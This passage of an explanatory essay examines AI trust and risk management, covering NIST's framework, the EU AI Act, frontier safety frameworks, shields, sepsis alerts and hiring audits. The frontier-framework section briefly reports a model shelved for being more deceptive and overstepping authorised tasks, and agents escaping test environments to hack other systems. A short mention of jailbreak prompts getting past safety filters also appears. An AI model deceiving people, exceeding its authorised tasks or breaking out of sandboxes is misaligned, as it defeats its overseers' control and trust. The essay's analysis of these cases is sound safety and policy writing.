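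People also trust some of the organisations behind AI more than others. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans soon after the 2018 Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal and found low to moderate trust in every kind of institution that might develop or manage AI. Respondents trusted university researchers most and Facebook least, though the scandal may have lowered trust in technology companies. None of the 33 papers had participants from the European Union, so the EU had little evidence about its own citizens on which to base its policy on trust.

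### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues have a more basic objection to that policy. They argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "of acceptable risk". The Commission proposed banning systems with unacceptable risks and requiring high-risk systems to pass an assessment before sale. Any remaining risks had to be acceptable, and a system that passed would count as trustworthy.

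One problem with the proposal is that developers would mostly have decided which risks were acceptable. They know their systems best, but they also want to sell them. The people affected by a system might judge its risks differently. For example, the sick patients passed over because of the health-care score would hardly have found its risks acceptable.

An assessment made before sale can also become outdated as a system's surroundings change. Laux and colleagues think trustworthiness has to be established repeatedly, through continuing checks and institutions that are accountable for their mistakes. They also doubt that a legal label could make people trust a system, since people would first have to trust the law and those who apply it.

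Their article is about the proposed AI Act, not the version the European Union later adopted. *Beyond trustworthy AI* finds a related gap in the final version, which promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* explains why a label might still be useful. Few people can examine an AI system for themselves, so the Act gives them proxies for trustworthiness, such as risk categories and the CE mark, which Europeans already know from toys and electrical goods. Regulators oversee the process behind the mark.

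This is a good argument for having a mark, but it does not make acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the mark supports one contract, that a system meets certain legal standards. A person claiming benefits may care about another, that the system will not wrongly accuse them of fraud. The mark is also only as reliable as the inspection behind it. Laux and colleagues noted that the proposal let developers choose and pay their own outside assessors, who would have had a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again.

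## How does risk management treat an ethical problem?

Before a company can put the CE mark on a high-risk AI system, it will have to show that it has managed the system's risks. Risk management treats an unfair decision much like a faulty valve, as a risk to reduce to an acceptable level.

### From faulty parts to bank models

Safety engineering took shape around the Second World War, when military operators realised that many accidents came from avoidable flaws in design, as Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) explain in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. One of its standard methods is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used on the space shuttle and in American nuclear power stations. They list the ways in which each part could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it. Then they multiply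 the scores:

priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

On a bicycle, a brake cable that might snap could score 9 × 2 × 4 = 72 and a slow puncture 3 × 6 × 2 = 36, so the cable takes priority. The scores are judgements, though they look objective, and multiplying them can hide a grave danger. A crack in the frame that would kill the rider but hardly ever occurs might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30 and rank below the puncture.

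A newer method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), looks for harm that can occur even if no part fails. Engineers draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback they receive. They then look for instructions that would be dangerous if given, not given or given at the wrong time. This suits a bank's loan model well. A manager who sets the approval cut-off too low finds out when borrowers default, but one who sets it too high gets no such warning, because the people the bank refuses never get the chance to show they would have repaid.

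The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) generalised the approach in 2009 with ISO 31000, a guide for any organisation and any kind of risk. An organisation decides how much risk it will take, identifies and analyses the risks it faces, treats those that are too large and keeps reviewing the results. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. Refusing a good customer is a risk to the bank because the bank loses business and might be sued. The harm to the customer counts only if avoiding it is one of the bank's objectives, so later frameworks for AI had to include harm to other people explicitly.

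Banks applied risk management to mathematical models well before most other businesses did. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance called for people who had not built a model to test and challenge it. Financial firms have also relied on audits for many years, as Hadley (2022) notes in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*.

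On 17 April 2026, American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps testing and monitoring as principles, but regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from them. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, although the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use them. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. The guidance would therefore cover a score learned from old applications but not a bank's written limit on applicants' debts.

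### A credit model with unequal errors

Suppose a bank uses a learned model to decide on 100,000 loan applications a year, 20,000 of them from members of an ethnic minority. The bank lends to a random sample of people the model would have refused, and finds that 5 per cent of minority applicants and 2 per cent of the rest would repay a loan but are refused by the model.

The bank could follow the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

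Governing applies at every stage. The bank's directors decide who is responsible for the model, who may switch it off and how much harm they will accept. Mapping means working out whom the model affects and what could go wrong. Someone has to think of unequal errors at this point, because if staff list only "refuses a good applicant", nobody may calculate a separate rate for the minority. Measuring produces the two error rates. Managing means deciding what to do about them, and the bank chooses to have people review the refusals. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) adds that the actions under these headings are not a checklist and their order is not fixed.

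The reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors in each group:

| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly refused by the model | 1,000 (5%) | 1,600 (2%) | 2,600 (2.6%) |
| Still refused after review | 400 (2%) | 640 (0.8%) | 1,040 (1.04%) |

By the usual measure this is a success, because 1,560 more people get the loans they should have had. The bank can also truthfully report that the gap between the two groups' rates of wrong refusal has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 1.2. But its critics can correctly reply that a minority applicant who would have repaid is still 2.5 times as likely as anyone else to be wrongly refused, the same ratio as before the review. (For simplicity, the rates are shares of all applicants, as if nearly all of them would have repaid.)

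The bank could also have its reviewers spend more of their time on minority applicants. They might then correct 792 errors in that group and 768 among everyone else, leaving 208 and 832 wrong refusals, or 1.04 per cent of each group. The total would still be 1,040, but 192 fewer minority applicants and 192 more of the others would be wrongly refused than under the first arrangement.

If every wrong refusal counts the same, the total harm gives no reason to prefer either arrangement. One argument for equal rates is that the minority may already have suffered from the loan officers' prejudice, which the model could have learned from their decisions. One argument against is that 192 people would lose a loan to make the percentages match. Another is that giving applicants more attention because of their ethnicity may be illegal. The bank should probably look for the cause of the unequal rates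 first. If the model underrates people with short credit histories, the reviewers could check every such application more carefully, whichever group it came from.

Comparing the model with human decisions is no simpler. NIST points out that managing the risks of a system that replaces people requires a baseline, which is difficult to establish. Suppose the bank's loan officers used to wrongly refuse 8 per cent of minority applicants and 4 per cent of the others. The model would then have made wrongful refusals less common in both groups, but minority applicants would have gone from being twice as likely as the others to be wrongly refused to 2.5 times as likely.

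NIST's framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is too much. That is reasonable for a framework meant to cover everything from spam filters to medical devices, but it means the bank can follow all four functions conscientiously and keep either arrangement. Still, without this method the directors might never have learned about the 1,000 people, just as hospitals used the health-care score without noticing which patients it missed.

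In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, and NIST is preparing a revised version. American discrimination law would still apply to the bank. But a company that relies on the framework to decide what to map may be less likely to look for unequal errors if the text no longer mentions them.

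An organisation that wants outside confirmation can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard requires the organisation to have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The certificate covers the organisation's procedures, not the results of any one model. The bank could therefore earn the certificate while the ratio stayed at 2.5, provided it had assessed the problem and recorded a decision about it.

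### The EU's risk classes and Article 9

The EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes its four risk classes. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risks, regulates high-risk uses tightly, requires transparency about limited-risk uses and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. A system's class depends mostly on what it is used for rather than how it works.

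The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates after this year's amendments:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibition of systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
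| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

Credit assessment is one of the listed uses, along with employment, education and law enforcement. The rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them by sixteen months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late preparation of technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies as reasons for the delay. As of December 2026, the Act therefore does not yet require anyone to manage the risks of the bank's model.

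When it does, the main duty will come from Article 9. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to repeat a cycle throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate the risks from intended use and from foreseeable misuse.
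3. Add any risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Take measures against the risks, starting with the design, then adding controls for what the design cannot remove, and giving users the information and training they need.

The measures must leave only risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify what level is acceptable or who decides. In practice the provider judges first, and a regulator or court may disagree later. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, but the final version requires this only as far as technically feasible. Legal scholars disagree about whether a provider may now stop once further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent. The technical standards are unlikely to settle this, because the acceptable error rate for a medical scanner is little help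 in setting one for loan decisions.

Article 9 requires providers to test a system against measures and thresholds set in advance. This stops a company from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results, but the company can still choose which measure and threshold to set. The credit model with human review would pass if its developer had required wrong refusals to stay below 1.5 per cent of all applicants, because its rate is 1.04 per cent. It would fail if the developer had required that no group's rate exceed 1.25 times another's. The developer makes the main moral decision when it sets the threshold, perhaps months before anyone runs a test.

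People who know that something went wrong tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which makes it hard for courts to review such decisions fairly. Some legal scholars therefore want courts to judge whether the provider reached its decision carefully with the information it had, as courts often do with company directors. This would be fair to careful developers, but it could also protect a developer that had thoroughly documented a bad moral choice.

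The bank also has duties as the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The 2024 wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* requires deployers of credit-scoring systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. To compare error rates, the bank must also know which applicants belong to the minority, but European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

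None of this compensates the people who are harmed. European countries must adopt new product liability rules by 9 December 2026, which let people claim for harm from defective software without proving fault. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss by itself, so the wrongly refused applicants would have to rely on other laws.

### Moor's agents under the Act

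The Act's requirements do not depend on whether a machine can reason about right and wrong. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, compares the Act with Moor's four kinds of ethical agent and concludes that most current AI systems are implicit agents, whose developers built in limits on their behaviour. On this reading, the Act makes the developers of implicit agents legally accountable for them. The comparison fits Article 9 well, since it requires providers to remove risks through design before they try anything else.

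But Moor's kinds depend on how a machine reaches its decisions, while the Act's classes depend mainly on what people use it for. A credit-scoring formula with three weights is high-risk under the Act even though it does no moral reasoning. A chatbot that discusses a user's duties at length might only have to be identified as a machine.

Czyszczoń proposes adding a system's complexity, autonomy and predictability to Moor's scheme. These factors would help to explain why a learned model needs closer supervision than a cash machine, but Czyszczoń does not set thresholds for them or test them on a range of real systems. Czyszczoń also claims that the Act classifies most current systems as high-risk, which is doubtful because the high-risk class covers only certain products and listed uses.

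### Frontier safety frameworks

Classifying AI systems by use works badly for the most advanced models, because the same model can write a poem or plan a cyberattack. Their developers manage the risk with frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks.

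A developer first chooses which dangers to watch, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development, and then sets a capability threshold for each. In the version of its framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological threat. Most frameworks have no such threshold for discrimination.

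The developer then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. It may have experts question the model, or compare how well people plan a dangerous task with and without the model. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of users and better protection against theft. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group made a recommendation, the company's leaders decided and a board committee oversaw them.

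Unlike a bank calculating its risks, an AI developer has no records from which to estimate how often a chatbot will help start an epidemic. The developer instead assesses whether the chatbot is capable of helping. It can also act before the evidence is clear. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not confirmed this.

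The obvious weakness is that one company chooses the dangers, writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides what to do, and it can rewrite the policy when a model is about to fail. Even so, one recent case suggests that a safety test can stop a company from doing something profitable. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

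This is better evidence than any published promise, because a delayed release costs money and helps competitors. But it is only one case, and OpenAI both set the standard and judged the result. The cost may also have been modest, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The reported problem was also how the model behaved, while the capability thresholds concern what a model can do.

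Since 2 August 2026 an outside authority, the European Commission, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

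A policy that only decides whether to release a model cannot prevent an accident of this kind, because the harm happens during the tests meant to inform that decision. The law may have the same gap. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could supervise a model closely once it is on sale but have little authority over the most dangerous stage of its development.

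### What practitioners actually do

Risk management is supposed to be a repeated process, but in practice it has often stopped after one round. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute about Australia's eight principles for AI. They found that the usual practice was a "done-once-and-forget type of risk assessment" during development. One team, for example, had completed a lengthy privacy assessment and added controls. This was good work, but a single assessment can't detect problems that appear later, when the data change or the system continues to learn.

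Broader aims often never became something a tester could check. One project was supposed to benefit the environment by forecasting how well a grass would grow. Its staff felt good about this, but the benefit remained a general objective. The interviewees also thought about some principles much more than others. Nineteen discussed reliability and safety, ten discussed fairness, and three discussed human-centred values such as rights and autonomy, although all 21 had received a summary of the eight principles beforehand. One interviewee thought explanations were needed only until a system had shown that it worked most of the time.

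These were mostly researchers, and few sold products to the public. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners closer to the market, whose job was to assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Interviewees from four of the companies described formal ethics reviews, so the work was already becoming more organised.

The main difficulty was that the people who found a risk could seldom fix it. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products, and ethicists and social scientists usually worked outside those teams. One ethics analyst said the product teams "just want to launch the product". Teams in a hurry could skip optional reviews. Some repairs would have taken months or years, and there were no clear rules about which ones could wait. After launch, companies had no rigorous way to find harm and mostly learned of it from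 users, journalists or outside auditors.

The practitioners disagreed about what an ethical risk was. Some defined it as harm to users or society, some as a breach of the company's published principles, and a smaller number as a violation of human rights. A product manager said that sociologists think about harm while engineers think about failure. An engineer might find no failure in the credit model, since it predicts repayment well, while a sociologist would see 1,000 people it had harmed.

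Rismani and colleagues also introduced the practitioners to FMEA and STPA, and concluded that both could give the practitioners' assessments more structure. This is weak evidence that the methods would work, because the explanations lasted about five minutes each, none of the practitioners was an expert in safety engineering, and nobody tried either method on a real product.

Both sets of interviews took place before the AI Act became law, and a legal duty to repeat the assessment may change these habits. Software could also make the assessment easier to repeat. *GUARD-D-LLM* (Narayanan and Vishwakarma, 2024) describes a tool in which thirty language-model agents look for risks in a proposed use of a language model, rank those risks and suggest remedies. Its designers acknowledge that it cannot check whether a remedy works, so a company would still need to measure the results, and such a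 tool would not change what the company rewards its product teams for.

### Can a right be one risk among others?

Critics of the whole approach object that people's rights should not be weighed against benefits. Risk management is closest to consequence-based ethics, because it adds up expected harms and looks for the cheapest way to reduce them. Someone who thinks in terms of duties would say that the bank owes each applicant equal treatment, even if treating some unequally would mean cheaper loans for thousands of others. The EU's agency for fundamental rights stresses that AI can profoundly affect these rights when it helps decide who receives public benefits or asylum (FRA, 2025). Yet Article 9 applies the same test of acceptable risk to rights as to health and safety.

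A second objection is that some harms cannot sensibly be given a number. Suppose a further round of human review would cost the bank €500,000 a year and catch half of the 1,040 remaining errors. If a wrong refusal costs an applicant €800 on average, the review prevents €416,000 of harm, which is less than it costs, but if the figure is €1,000, it prevents €520,000 and is worth paying for. Nobody can measure the loss precisely enough to decide between these figures, especially if it includes the humiliation of being turned away. A bank that does not want to pay can choose the lower figure, and it can also choose whichever measure of fairness its model passes.

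Defenders of risk management can reply that the law already weighs most rights against other interests. Under European discrimination law, a practice that looks neutral but puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. This test is stricter than weighing overall harms against benefits, because a bank must show that its model is necessary, which is hard if a less harmful model would serve the same purpose. The AI Act also bans certain uses outright, however profitable they might be.

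They can also reply that refusing to measure harms does not protect anyone's rights. Someone found the unequal refusals only by calculating two percentages. For harms that are hard to measure, a company can write down its reasons and have a named director approve them, which at least gives a regulator something to question.

These replies seem enough to defend the method, but only if rights limit the calculation rather than being weighed in it as one more harm. The bank could first require that no group's rate of wrong refusals exceed 1.25 times another's, and then minimize the total number of wrong refusals within that limit. The same reviewers, making the same 1,560 corrections, could meet that limit by leaving 247 wrong refusals in the minority and 793 among everyone else. The figure of 1.25 is itself a moral choice that clearly affects the applicants, but neither NIST's framework nor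 the AI Act requires the bank to ask them about it.

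## Do guardrails work in high-risk applications?

A limit like the bank's 1.25 protects applicants only if something enforces it once the model is in use. Guardrails can do this at five points:

| Where the guardrail acts | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Replacing a misleading label before training | Someone noticing the fault |
| Permitted actions | A hard rule, or a "shield" that blocks a learning system's unsafe actions | A precise description of what is unsafe |
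| Outputs | A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent | Recognising a dangerous answer |
| Decisions | A doctor who checks a warning before treating the patient | Time, information and authority to disagree |
| After release | Monitoring, independent audits and recall | Access to results and the power to act on them |

Changing the data can be very effective against known faults, as the new label for the health-care score was. Filters can stop dangers that remain after training. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested filters on 10,000 prompts designed to trick its model Claude into giving dangerous information about weapons. The prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants got past the filters at all eight levels.

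### How a shield works

A shield is a program that blocks any action by a learning system that could lead to a breach of a written safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and learns by trial and error how to use the least energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

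1. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen.
2. They describe roughly how the tank can behave. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out.
3. A program treats the problem as a game against the tank, which may do anything the description allows. It finds every situation from which the controller can keep to the rules whatever the water does.
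4. While the controller runs, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those situations.

The shield therefore acts before there is any visible danger. Suppose the tank contains 94 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. If 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out, the tank reaches its limit of 100, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank contains more than 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until there are 4 litres, because a tank with 3 litres could be dry three seconds after the valve closes.

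A designer can have the shield give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or have it replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacing choices works even on a system that has finished training, and it requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. But because the shield always corrects unsafe actions, the learner may never learn to avoid them, and then nobody can safely switch the shield off.

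In simulations, a car that learned without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed. The shielded systems performed at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster.

These benefits depend on the engineers' description being right. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that a shield needs at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool, demonstrated in small grid worlds, that builds this model automatically from the simulated world, but nobody can do the same for a hospital ward.

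Like other fixed limits, shields are poorly suited to fairness. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that it presents as related to shields, Arkin's governor and Winfield's consequence engine. The filter uses a set of weighted norms, which can include fairness, and corrects an action more the more seriously it breaks them. But someone has to choose the weights, and a filter that balances norms against the original action no longer guarantees that the system will keep to any of them.

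### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The main guardrails were the doctors and nurses who received its alerts, and any tests of the model that a hospital ran on its own patients. Hospitals commonly install such tools without running those tests.

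In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, catching only 33 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly nine in ten of which did not involve sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert was most likely to help.

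Epic's own figures were better. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis. Billing codes, like the financial data behind the health-care score, are a poor measure of patients' medical condition.

Accuracy also depended on the hospital. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this measure ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83 in outside tests of Epic's first model. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse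 in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of the criticisms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
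|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring a patient with sepsis above one without | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one health system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses.

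Even the 60 per cent figure is too high. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. With them included, the model would have caught only about 42 per cent of cases.

Independent testing exposed the first model's faults and probably helped to improve it. But more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first version in August 2025, because published test results do not force anyone to change. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new model saved lives.

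There is some evidence that an alarm can help patients if the hospital plans the response. In a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) sent a sepsis warning to a pharmacist as well as to the emergency doctors. Patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. They also spent more days alive and out of hospital, which is an outcome patients care about, though the trial covered only one hospital and about 600 patients.

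### When an approved model changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some medical software before sale, but this does not guarantee better predictions. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an accuracy of 0.81 in an outside test, on the same measure by which Epic's second version achieved between 0.82 and 0.92. (The patients were different, so the comparison is rough.)

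Approval is also harder to interpret when software changes. Each of the four health systems adjusted Epic's second model to its own past patients, so each used a slightly different version. For products it reviews, the FDA can now approve a plan for future changes together with the product. The manufacturer states which changes it may make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider has planned and assessed in advance.

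These plans cover changes to the software but not distribution shift, which only monitoring can detect. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of medical AI in everyday use.

### New York's hiring audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year for differences by sex and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

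For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many employers had broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

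The audits are also weak. An auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected most often to get an impact ratio. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws might apply.

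Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find and reported that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found that nearly all the individual ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because each audit contains many ratios.

Missing data on applicants' sex or ethnicity makes the ratios unreliable. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30 per cent, and the true ratio is 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio is about 1.27. This is an extreme case, but 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. On the extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could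 be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others in sex and ethnicity, 28 per cent could still be below 0.8.

Some auditors did not use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there is too little historical data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Such an audit does not show how the tool treats people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also does not specify whether an auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

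Official enforcement was no better. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it.

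The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the agency to enforce the law more aggressively in general under its new commissioner. The city has also been slow to govern its own AI. McDonough (2026) reports in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* that the city had only partly carried out 2023 recommendations on how government should use AI.

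Three years after the audits began, nobody knows whether they have reduced discrimination. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and that study may provide some evidence.

### Can people catch a machine's mistakes?

Many rules rely on a person to review a machine's recommendations. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of these suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46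 per cent. Real systems may make fewer mistakes, but reviewers who rarely see a mistake may become less watchful.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and found that they generally assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argued that the evidence contradicts this assumption and that the policies can do harm. A promise of human review makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software it might otherwise have had to reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green wanted agencies, before using an algorithm, to show that it was appropriate and that the planned oversight worked, and to submit this evidence to public review.

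The best evidence that people can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could compare the score with what callers had told them. People may therefore be good reviewers when they have information that the machine lacks. The study covered only one agency, and its staff did not catch every error.

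Another reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone refused a benefit may want a person to hear their side and explain the decision. That is a good reason to have an appeal, but the appeal is worth little if the person hearing it cannot change the result.

Green's argument is therefore convincing against laws that only require a human somewhere in the process, but it is much weaker against human review that has been tested, which Green's own proposal would allow.

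### The school in Minab

Human review also matters in military targeting, where a mistake can kill many people at once. The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

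Accounts of the cause differ. Press reports that cite American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it remains unclear what AI contributed.

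The possible causes call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a person who checked the target against the same records might have approved it too, and a hard rule against striking schools would have failed if the records did not show a school there. The remedy would be fresh information from another source. If staff ignored warnings, somebody needed the power to stop the strike until staff had dealt with the warnings. If people relied too much on AI, they may have needed more time or a reason to doubt it.

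People probably had little time to check each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so even twenty teams working without a break would have had less than half an hour for each. But people may have checked many of the targets before the war began, so the pace alone does not prove that anyone was careless.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) objects that the debate about military AI concentrates on legal compliance, although a lawful act can still be wrong. Schwarz sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects. This is a fair criticism of the idea that engineers can build responsibility into a weapon. But legal rules are still useful, because they give investigators something definite to check.

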